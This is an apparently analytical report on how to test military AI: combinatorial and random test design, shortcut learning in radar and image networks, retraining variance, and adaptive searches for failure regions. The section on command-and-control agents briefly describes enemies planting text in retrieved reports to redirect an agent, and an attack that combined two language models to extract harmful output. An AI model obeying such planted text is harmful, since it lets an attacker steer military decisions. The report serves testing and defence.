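The factors in these experiments have meaning only within one input. "The third word is hidden" means something different in every sentence, and the important interactions change from sentence to sentence. A tester, however, wants to know the effect of dusk averaged over many scenes. Fog and dusk also alter every patch of an image at once, whereas these experiments only compare present patches with hidden ones and provide no data on dim or blurred ones.

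Suppose a truck detector needs to see both the windscreen and the wheels. Glare hides the windscreen when the sun is low and the camera points towards the sun. Grass hides the wheels when the grass is tall and the camera is low. The network's rule is simple and involves only two patches, but its failures depend on four operating conditions because of how the scene hides those patches. A factorial experiment on those conditions would find a four-factor interaction.

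Conversely, a network might have thousands of interactions among patches, yet darkness might weaken all of them together. The tester would then see one large main effect of light. Testers have to vary operating conditions directly to learn how those conditions interact.

### Combining several kinds of image damage

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and a colleague (2026) tested five networks, including a detector for driving scenes and a traffic-sign classifier, on inputs with up to four changes at once. For the driving detector, the changes were shifts in position, scale, contrast and brightness.

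In the main experiment, each of three changes had six levels, from none to severe, giving 216 combinations. The researchers measured the network's accuracy with no change, with every single change and with every pair of changes, 91 combinations in all. They then trained a surrogate model on those results and used it to predict accuracy for the remaining 125 combinations, where all three changes were present.

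The aggregate error was below 7 per cent. Across all 216 combinations, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, though that count includes the combinations used for training. Predictions were less reliable for the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at least moderately severe, with an average error as high as 10.9 points for one network. With four changes, adding some results from combinations of three improved the predictions.

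This supports the classical assumptions reasonably well for average performance. It also shows that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose blur alone leaves 50 per cent of vehicles detected, darkness alone does the same, and the two act independently. Together they leave 25 per cent. Adding the two losses would predict that no vehicles are detected, so an analyst working with percentages finds an interaction. The interaction disappears if the analyst uses the logarithm of the detection rate, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Testers should therefore check whether a simple change of scale removes an interaction before concluding that a network behaves in a complicated way.

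Arif and colleagues started by assuming independence and proposed a statistical test for it. They warn that their predictions can fail when three changes have a joint effect that does not appear in any pair. The prediction errors were smaller for the driving detector and a language task than for networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs.

### Individual inputs are less predictable

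Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, followed individual inputs instead of averages and got very different results. They gave vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs and altered both the images and the wording. They used five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text error, such as typing mistakes, each at four strengths, for a total of 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change.

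In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". On this question, the model passed all 40 tests with a single change and failed only four of the 400 combinations.

Such failures were rare for any given combination but affected many questions:

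| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed unaltered and under all 40 single changes | 540 | 658 |
| Failures across all their combined tests | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Questions that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |

The two changes interact for more than a quarter of the questions, but averaging over the combinations would hide most of this effect. About 90 per cent of the failures happened again when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so random variation does not explain most of them. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and Wan and Wang caution that larger ones may give different figures.

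The results also count against testing only at the extremes, as a two-level design does. Of the questions that passed all single changes and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14 per cent with Qwen2.5-VL and 11 per cent with Qwen3-VL failed at some milder combination. This is partly because the text errors fell on different letters at different strengths, so a stronger change did not always include the weaker one. Real conditions have a similar problem, because heavier rain does not put drops in the same places on a lens as lighter rain does.

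Covering arrays did not do well when Wan and Wang tried them. They treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate factors and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of levels. On average, the arrays found 53 per cent of the vulnerable questions with Qwen2.5-VL and 57 per cent with Qwen3-VL. Testing the strongest changes first found 65 and 68 per cent with the same number of tests. Random selection found about 43 and 44 per cent, so the arrays were only modestly better than chance.

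The number of conditions behind a failure also depends on how the tester defines a factor. "Mild blur with moderate misreading" combines four levels if kind and strength are separate factors, so an array of strength two may leave it out. If "mild blur" is one level of an image factor and "moderate misreading" is one level of another factor, the same failure needs only two conditions, but covering all pairs then means running all 400 combinations. A claim that failures need at most two conditions is meaningless without the list of factors.

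### Driving networks and aircraft in satellite images

Researchers have used covering arrays to test neural networks for driving since at least 2018. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a simulator-based tool that uses a covering array to choose the discrete properties of a scene, then searches the continuous properties for values that lead to failures. The paper suggests that a detector may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties because of its training data or its structure.

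Its successor, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), supports the approach with studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90 per cent of software failures. The studies concern software in general rather than detectors. Both works warn that a failure may need a combination of more conditions than the array covers, and recommend adding random tests.

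Chandrasekaran and others took a simpler approach in 2021. They applied pairs of changes, such as blur with rotation, to a small set of driving images, according to Arif and colleagues. Testing pairs can show that pairs cause failures, but not how many more failures need three conditions. There seems to be no public tally of the share of network failures triggered by one condition, two conditions and so on, like the one Kuhn and colleagues compiled for software. The closest figures are from *M3-Test*, where the failures needed both an image change and a text change.

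Erin Lanus and Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech, with funding from DOT&E, have studied which combinations of conditions are missing from a network's training data. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a network that learned to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A network trained on the northern images did no worse when tested on the southern ones. The northern data covered 10 per cent more of the southern pairs of conditions than the southern data covered of the northern pairs.

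This is consistent with missing pairs causing the drop, though two regions can differ in many other ways. In a more controlled comparison using handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues found higher performance on test images whose combinations all appeared in training than on images with missing combinations.

With ten factors at five levels each, even 10,000 training scenes that all differed would include only about one in a thousand of the full combinations. A network that failed on all the others would be useless, so any network that works must handle most new combinations of familiar conditions. Missing combinations therefore cannot fully explain its failures, which is some reason to expect that failures often involve fewer factors than the full list.

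Lanus and Freeman also describe a procedure for finding which factors matter:

1. Build a test set that covers every combination of interest.
2. Leave one combination out of the training data and train a network from scratch, keeping the amount of data and the training method the same.
3. Compare its performance on test images with and without the missing combination.
4. Repeat for each of the other combinations.

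For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, terrain type and hour of day affected both recall (the share of real aircraft that the network found) and precision (the share of its detections that were real). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from straight down affected neither. This looks like effect sparsity, since some factors mattered and one did not. But Lanus and Freeman report only which differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, so the results do not show whether pairs mattered less than single factors. The procedure also measures the effect of leaving something out of training, which differs from the effect of meeting it in service.

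### Few published effect sizes

The most direct evidence would be a designed experiment on a military neural network, with published main effects and interactions. Very few such experiments are public. Zheng and colleagues write that design of experiments (DOE) is "not widely used in AI literature".

A 2023 report to DOT&E by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC), a Pentagon-sponsored group of universities, surveyed more than 200 papers on testing AI. It found that the academic literature concentrates on what the Pentagon would call developmental testing. This leaves less research for operational testers, who most need to know how conditions combine in the field.

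Zheng and colleagues describe one designed experiment, by Lian and others in 2021. It compared a convolutional network with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on two biological datasets. The factors were the algorithm, the dataset, the shares of three classes in the training data, and how the shares in the test data differed from those. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 252 results, and fitted a model with main effects and interactions. Balanced training data generally gave higher accuracy, and XGBoost did better on both datasets. The best mix of classes depended on the dataset, which is an interaction. The experiment shows that design of experiments can work on learned systems, but its factors describe how developers train a classifier, not the weather or terrain in which someone uses it.

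Testers of language-model systems are at an earlier stage. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, O'Brien (2025) proposes factors and levels for testing military systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The factors cover the users, their tasks, the documents, the system and its answers. The paper's tables list more than forty variables, such as the user's expertise, typing errors, false assumptions in the question and whether two documents contradict each other.

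O'Brien warns that even a simple system soon has too many factors to test and tells evaluators to prioritise. The article draws on other researchers' work to suggest which factors may matter, but it does not estimate the size of any effect, so testers have to choose largely by judgement. Some of its suggestions would produce useful estimates. For example, O'Brien recommends asking the same question with and without a typing error, and the average difference in success is the main effect of the error. The *M3-Test* results are a reason to repeat such pairs under other conditions. In both Qwen models, blur with mistyped letters was the combination most likely to cause a failure when the model had passed with each change alone.

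For perception networks, testers can often check sparsity instead of assuming it. A full factorial on five two-level factors has only 32 combinations. With 1,000 labelled images for each, it takes 32,000 runs of the network, which is little work for a computer. Testers can then estimate every interaction separately, including the one among all five factors, and the standard error of each effect is well under one percentage point. Most of the effort goes into collecting or simulating enough labelled scenes for each combination. Testers would also have to repeat the check after retraining.

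## How many conditions would have to be tested, and can they all be listed?

Testers with a store of labelled images can test every combination of five two-level factors, but the number of combinations grows quickly as factors and levels are added. A test range that ran one combination every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 186 years to run all 9,765,625 combinations of ten factors at five levels each.

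A military system would have to be tested against many more than ten factors. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook lists ten for weather alone: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. It lists about eight for terrain, including vegetation, obstacles, snow and the hardness of the ground, and seven for background clutter, including pedestrians, wildlife and uninvolved friendly forces. The enemy's possible actions and the system's own teammates add more. The department estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions.

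That estimate is easy to reproduce. The 25 weather, terrain and clutter factors have about 34 million combinations at two levels each, 847 billion at three and 300 quadrillion at five. The total therefore depends heavily on how many levels testers give each factor. Some combinations, such as falling snow at 40 °C, never occur. A computer that scored 1,000 images a second would finish the ten-factor list in under three hours but would need 27 years for the 847 billion combinations. Testers would also have to produce the images.

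The 47-factor missile defence study showed that a system can still be tested when its factors combine in a huge number of ways. But designs like that one assume that only a few factors have large effects (effect sparsity) and that single factors and simple interactions matter more than complex interactions (effect hierarchy). These assumptions describe a network's average performance better than its individual failures.

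### What random tests can find

Random testing needs neither smoothness nor sparse effects. The earlier formula for missions without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that n independent random tests all miss a failure region that fills a share p of the factor space. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, the tester sets that expression to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

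Finding a failure region that fills 0.1 per cent of the space takes 2,995 tests, or three weeks at one test every ten minutes. If the region fills a small share p of the space, the number of tests is close to 3/p. That number does not depend on how many factors there are, so a thousand factors need no more tests than ten, provided the region fills the same share of the space.

That proviso matters, because regions shrink as failures become more specific. With five levels per factor, a failure that needs several factors to be at particular levels fills these shares:

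| Factors that must each be at one level | Share of the space | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 373 |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 1,871 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 9,361 |

Each extra condition multiplies the number of tests needed by about five. If the failure depends on all ten factors, random testing takes 29 million tests, three times as many as it takes to run every combination once, because random draws repeat some combinations.

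If the network fails on only 30 per cent of runs inside the 0.1 per cent region, the tester needs 9,985 tests to have the same chance of seeing a failure there. The 95 per cent chance applies to a single region, so if the network has 20 separate regions of that size, 2,995 tests will miss one of them on average.

Testing on this scale isn't feasible when people are part of the system. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI testing usually relies on massive numbers of tests, whereas a trial with human operators might get tens of participants at best. Simulated operators would help, but Helmer and colleagues thought there was no validated way to simulate them yet.

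Testers could run fewer tests by counting evidence they already have. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) propose that the government could do this if it had access to the model, its training data and its engineering records. Their statistical framework treats earlier evidence as a number of imaginary tests and adds the real results to them. If simulation results count as 1,000 tests without a failure, testers would need about 2,000 real tests instead of 2,995. The figure of 1,000 would be hard to justify, because a simulator that leaves out the condition behind a failure will never reproduce that failure, however many times it is run. Freeman and Wach tried parts of the framework on football video and small drones but did not measure whether it reduced the number of tests needed.

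### How often will each condition occur in war?

After 2,995 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time when conditions are drawn in the same proportions as in the tests. A commander wants to know how often it will fail on missions, where those conditions can occur in different proportions.

A detector might fail only when snow is on the ground and the sun is low. If the tester samples the levels of each factor evenly, those conditions might occur together in one test in a thousand. In a desert campaign they would never occur together, and in a northern winter they might do so on one mission in twenty.

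The gap between the two numbers has a limit if the tester can compare the proportions. Suppose that no condition is more than W times as common in war as in the tests. Then

failure rate in war ≤ W × failure rate in the tests.

With W = 50, a limit of 0.1 per cent in testing becomes 5 per cent in war. The snow example reaches exactly 5 per cent. But a tester has to know the wartime proportions to know W, and Sparrow and colleagues doubted anyone would know them. An enemy that discovers the weakness can also raise W by attacking over snow at dawn.

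Missions also change after testing ends. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. It also gives hypothetical examples, such as a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and is later needed in a war where the enemy jams GPS. People worked out the new tactics for the bomb and could notice when they were not working, but an autonomous system may have to cope with a new mission by itself.

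If a condition never occurred in the tests, no value of W is large enough. A tester can plan for a missing condition that was listed but too expensive to test, but planning is much harder when nobody thought of the condition.

### Factors that nobody named

In classical trials, testers use randomisation to guard against factors they haven't listed. For example, they fire shots in random order so that a change in the wind is unlikely to coincide with a change in range. This only works for factors that vary during the trial. If every run takes place over dry grass, randomising the order cannot show what happens over mud.

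Neural networks are unusually exposed to this problem because using the grass may improve their results on the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called decision rules "shortcuts" if they score well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

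Test designers call this aliasing. If right and top are coded +1, and left and bottom −1, the product of the two codes is +1 for every star and −1 for every moon, so shape is an alias of the interaction between horizontal and vertical position. In the eight-shot missile trial, the testers chose their half fraction and could work out which effects it mixed together, but nobody chooses the aliases in a set of training photographs. A test set from the same source has the same aliases, so more test pictures of that kind would only have confirmed the high score.

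Geirhos and colleagues also collected less artificial cases. Some networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. One that looked for pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital from clues such as a metal token on the scan, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour, despite having poor colour vision. The experimenters had listed colour as a factor but not smell, and they later found that the rats were smelling the paint.

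All of this was known by 2020, but radar recognition still has the problem. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image in the MSTAR collection, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained and tested on these frames named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It scored 99.1 per cent with the whole image and 98.5 per cent with little but the vehicle. A high score on whole images therefore doesn't show that the network is using the vehicle, even though the vehicle is enough for a high score.

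MSTAR's vehicles stood in a single grass field, which makes this kind of shortcut more likely. A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The same network still scored 63.3 per cent on it with the vehicle removed, while guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

Shaya then trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. The network would have passed a trial over sandstone, however many ranges and angles the trial covered.

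The background explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Removing it raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, recovering 8 of the 74 points lost. The background's effect may be larger than this, because some ground remained visible around most vehicles. But other differences between the scenes probably matter more. A tester who guessed that background was the hidden factor and corrected for it would still have a network that failed about two times in three.

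Pretraining on radar data did not help either. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the first network on whole images and scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was missing. It reached only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. Shaya tried only one training recipe for this network, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Another of Shaya's experiments showed that how well a network recognises a vehicle can depend on which other vehicles the developer had pictures of, a factor few testers would think to list. When a network had no training images within 45 degrees of the radar's downward angle in the test, it recognised 22.4 per cent of vehicles. When it had images at the test angle for most types of vehicle but not for a few, it recognised only 9.0 per cent of those few, usually mistaking them for types it had been trained on at that angle. Adding data on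 friendly vehicles could therefore make a network worse at recognising enemy vehicles.

Vision-language models also take shortcuts. The benchmark paper *GridVQA-X* (2026) reviews evidence that these models often link a noun, colour or shape in the question directly to a likely answer and ignore how the objects are arranged. *PragMatch* (2026), another benchmark paper, cites work by Chi and others in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without seeing the diagrams.

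### Equal scores, different networks

Networks trained on identical data can learn different rules, so a shortcut in the data may not affect them all in the same way. Testers therefore often can't find it once and watch for it in later versions.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on standard photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard photographs was a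 poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

That spread matters little to a tester who mainly wants to know whether pixelation is dangerous, because every copy did badly and the 56-point loss is much larger than the differences between copies. Results on broad trends should often hold after retraining with a new seed.

Finer predictions carry over less well from one version of a network to the next. Suppose a network detects 80 per cent of trucks in 1,000 independent scenes. Its 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rates of successive versions vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the margin for predicting the next version's rate is 7.1 points. Testing the first version on a million scenes would reduce this only to 6.7. To narrow the margin further, the tester needs results from several versions, which means asking the developer to train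 them.

Individual failures carry over least reliably from one copy to another. On average, a pair of copies from the 50 gave different labels to 16 per cent of standard photographs and to 51 per cent of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Yet average accuracy on the unusual photographs varied by only 0.2 points from copy to copy. Retraining can therefore change which images a network gets wrong while leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged, so a list of failure regions from the last trial may be out of date.

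D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on images from familiar cameras. A military equivalent would be fitting a new sensor to an existing drone.

Recent work finds much larger differences after a second stage of training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on text about the positions of cities, changing only the random seeds. After this first stage, called pretraining, the networks' scores were within 5 per cent of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network, training it further on a new geometry task that used cities either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged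 from 7 to 50 per cent. The pretraining scores did not predict which networks would do well. Of the 27 networks with the best scores, only two were among the 15 that later did well, about what chance would produce.

In most of the networks that Yang and Park checked, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. If this holds for military systems, a tester has more reason to reuse old results when the developer has fine-tuned the same base network again than when the developer has switched to a new one. Whether it does is very uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from tiny networks and an artificial task.

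The random seed used in fine-tuning can affect a model's safety. In the most extreme case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, a small language model fine-tuned twice on the same data scored 0.73 for harmful answers with one seed and 0.82 with the other.

If developers train many copies of a network and field the one that tests best, that copy may not keep its lead on new inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares copies by how many inputs each provably handles the same way after any sufficiently small change. For networks that read handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31 per cent. Much of the best copy's advantage there may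 have been luck.

Some systems may keep learning in service, so they change without anyone retraining them. The Department of Defense imagines a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its earlier test results then describe a previous version, and testers would have to notice the change before they knew to add "brown ground" to the list of conditions.

### Agents that choose their own inputs

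Someone testing a truck detector knows that the input will be an image. Agents built on language models are less predictable, because they work towards a goal in a series of steps, choosing which databases to search, which tools to use and sometimes which other agents to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it launched Agent Network, which uses such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders.

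Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what that promise would require. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the description stated it or directly implied it. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They arrived at eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

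| What established tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | It puts together new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses sources while it runs |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory links one run to another |
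| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification fixes |
| A human can supervise and step in | It may act too fast or too opaquely for a person to follow |

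The second assumption matters most for listing the factors. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and decides which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult. If it can choose from ten sources at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, not counting differences in what the sources contain. Those contents also don't divide into levels. A retrieved report can act as an instruction as well as information, so an enemy who plants text in it may be able to redirect the agent even if the report passes a format check.

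Testers can still fix the scenario and the available tools, but the agent's choices then get mixed up with the factors being tested. For example, a tester might compare runs with and without jamming. Under jamming, the agent might stop querying the radar and rely on a two-hour-old allied report. Richard and colleagues warn that testers cannot then attribute the difference in results to the planned factor alone.

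This problem limits the experiment, but the results are still useful. If the tester assigns jamming at random and resets the agent between runs, the comparison still estimates jamming's total effect, including its effect on what the agent reads. But it doesn't show how much of that effect came from the old report, and the estimate may not hold next week, when the same sources contain different information. Replaying recorded sources would restore some control, but a recording would only cover queries that someone expected the agent to make.

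Resetting the agent makes the runs closer to independent, but it also means testing a different system from the one that would be fielded. An agent in service would keep its memory from one watch to the next, and that memory is part of what makes it useful.

Teams of agents add further combinations to test. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by using them together. They suggest treating team structure as a test factor and using covering arrays to choose which structures to try. Covering arrays rely on the premise that failures need only a few conditions at once, which they say nobody has validated for such systems.

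Human staff officers also choose their own sources, remember earlier events and change their priorities, and no army tests them in every combination of conditions. This only partly supports using agents without such testing, because officers have different weaknesses, while every copy of an agent may have the same one.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave, though they think narrower ones are possible. They did not assess how testers might show that human supervision works. Classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and public documents tend to leave out the informal skill of people who run test ranges. The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts. Above all, they mostly inferred the strain on the eight assumptions from descriptions of the tests and the agents, and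 did not run an agent through any of the 240 practices.

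## How do testers propose to search a space too large for any fixed design?

A classical design fixes every test condition before the first run. Testers can instead choose each new condition after seeing the earlier results, which lets them concentrate on the parts of the factor space where the system performs poorly. They still need a list of factors to vary, so this doesn't help them find conditions that nobody thought of.

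In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense wanted this kind of sequential search for worst cases, alongside designed experiments for average performance.

Testers have to keep the results of random sampling separate from the results of a search for failures. Suppose 200 missions drawn at random include 10 failures, and a search through another 200 finds 100. The failure rate estimated from the random missions is about 5 per cent. Pooling all 400 would give 27.5 per cent, a figure that depends mostly on how good the search was at finding failures. The search may still have produced the more useful finding, such as a combination of conditions in which the system nearly always fails.

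### Choosing the next test

The simplest sequential search varies one factor. Suppose a network detects a particular truck at 2 km and misses it at 4 km. The tester tries 3 km, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests locate the change to within 2 metres, whereas a fixed design with evenly spaced tests would need 1,023. The method assumes that the network gives the same result every time at a given range. If the network loses and regains the truck several times as the range increases, the search finds only one of the changes.

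With several factors, testers need a model to tell them where to look:

1. They list the factors, their ranges and the ways of scoring a run.
2. They run a first batch of tests spread across the factor space.
3. They fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of the system, to the results.
4. They use the model to pick the next tests, usually where it predicts poor performance or where its predictions are most uncertain.
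5. They run those tests, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

The fourth step needs a rule for trading off poor performance against uncertainty. A common one is to test wherever

μ(x) − 2σ(x)

is lowest, where μ(x) is the predicted performance under condition x and σ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a network will detect 95 per cent of vehicles in desert, 80 per cent in forest and 90 per cent in snow, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 15 points. The rule gives 93, 76 and 60, so the next test is in snow, even though the model expects forest to be worse. If the snow test goes well, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search moves on to the forest.

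### Searching for an underwater vehicle's limits

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built one of the best-documented military search tools, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). It looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which an underwater vehicle must reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to get home. Moving one obstacle by 0.01 on the map's scale makes the difference between a collision and a safe return without reaching the waypoint.

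RAPT groups the results by type and picks out pairs of neighbouring tests that ended differently, each marking a boundary between outcomes. Such a pair helps engineers diagnose a failure, because the two tests differ only slightly. It is also a good candidate for a live run at a test range. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes trials at the US Navy's Keyport test facility that repeated five of these boundary cases from simulation on a real vehicle. In one, the vehicle entered a forbidden area, and in others it abandoned a waypoint or the whole mission.

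The search can take many runs. In one of Mullins's illustrations, with only two factors, the model still gave large areas much the same priority after 50 runs. After 550, it predicted the boundaries much more sharply. Those 550 runs are few for a computer, but far more than would be feasible in most live trials.

Random variation makes boundaries harder to find. Mullins and colleagues simulated a vehicle in 40,000 scenarios, varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a forbidden area, and ran each scenario ten times. The vehicle's sonar could detect the obstacle but not the forbidden area, so it had to rely on an estimate of its own position, which drifted. Its software planned its path without allowing for the drift. In one scenario, one run succeeded completely, another stayed safe but failed the mission, and a third completed the mission but broke a safety rule.

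To measure how much this variation harms a search, Mullins and colleagues used artificial test functions whose true boundaries they knew. They compared their adaptive search with a Sobol design, which spreads its points evenly regardless of the results. When the boundaries were sharp, the adaptive search put more of its tests close to them than the Sobol design did. This advantage shrank as random variation blurred the boundaries. At a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale that ran from 0 to 0.4, the adaptive search spread its tests much as the Sobol design did.

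If one truck becomes undetectable at 2.5 km and another at 3.5 km, a hit or miss on a single image at 3 km is weak evidence of where performance changes. The tester can average over many trucks at each range, which multiplies the number of images needed, or keep the truck and background fixed and vary only the conditions. The second option gives a sharp boundary, but only for that truck.

### Smoothness comes back in the surrogate model

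Many adaptive searches use a Gaussian process as the surrogate model, so they depend on its estimate of ℓ, the distance over which the response stays similar.

In the example of the invented network with blind sun angles between 60° and 66°, a tester might have results for 45° and 90°. If ℓ is 90°, the model's standard deviation halfway between them falls to about 4 per cent of its value before testing. If ℓ is 3°, it stays at almost 100 per cent. A search would skip the gap in the first case and test it in the second, even though the results are the same. Steady scores like these favour the long ℓ, so the search would probably miss the blind angles.

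Finding a failure can also make the search much less focused, because a standard Gaussian process uses the same ℓ everywhere. One abrupt drop can shorten the estimated ℓ for the whole space, which leaves the model uncertain almost everywhere.

Some models allow predicted results to jump between neighbouring test conditions. A decision tree divides the factor space into blocks and makes a separate prediction for each. Analysts can also fit a different Gaussian process in each block. A classifier predicts only whether a run will pass or fail, so it doesn't need to model a gradual change between the two. RAPT's best search method favoured places where it predicted that results would vary widely and that were far from any earlier test.

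These models also change which tests make a good first batch. In *An Application of Automated Machine Learning Within a Data Farming Process*, Serré and Amyot-Bourgeois (2022), of Canada's defence department, trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated air defence would destroy every incoming threat. They varied six factors, including the number of threats and the defence's range, and checked the predictions on 10,000 new random combinations. Classifiers trained on full factorial designs generally did worst, and were consistently beaten by those trained on other designs of the same size, including random ones. One likely reason is that a full factorial with 4,096 runs includes only four values of each factor, while a random design includes many more.

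For most of the classifiers, adding new conditions helped more than increasing the repetitions of each condition from 20 to 100. Logistic regression, an older model that fits a smooth S-shaped curve, gained little from more conditions but outperformed the others when there were few, so it is still a reasonable choice for a small test. The system in this study was a conventional simulation, which may have been easier to predict than a neural network.

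All of these models still assume that neighbouring conditions resemble each other to some extent. If performance is normal right up to the edge of a failure region, earlier results give no sign of the region, and testers find it only by luck or by placing their tests close together. A search guided by those results would do no better than a well-spread design. Suppose a failure region covers one-thirtieth of the range of each of three factors. It fills one part in 27,000 of the space, so random testing would need about 81,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

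Searches work much better when some measurement worsens gradually before the system fails. A detector's confidence in a vehicle might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as the sun nears the angles at which the detector misses it, while the detector still counts the vehicle as found. A search can follow that decline toward the failure if it uses the confidence score, but not if it records only hits and misses. RAPT's simulation similarly records how close its vehicle came to the forbidden area, as well as whether it entered.

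Irrelevant factors also slow a search, because they make similar conditions look far apart. Mullins's method uses the search's own results to estimate how strongly each factor affects the scores, then scales the factors accordingly. This helps most under effect sparsity, when only a few factors matter.

### When the search finds nothing

An adaptive search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the system may be very good or the search may be poor. A long run of passes in random tests puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the same run in an adaptive search does not, because the tester didn't draw the conditions at random.

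Testers can estimate how many failure regions a search has missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 regions, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's regions. If it found two-thirds of all regions, there are about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy failures and miss the hard ones. It also doesn't cover failures that neither team's simulator can produce.

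### Searching a simulator

Because adaptive searches need many runs, testers usually carry them out in simulation. The Department of Defense points out in its February guidebook that automated tools for sequential, adversarial testing all assume an accredited simulation, one that officials have approved for a particular use. For a perception network, testers can search a store of labelled images instead, but this limits them to scenes that someone has already photographed.

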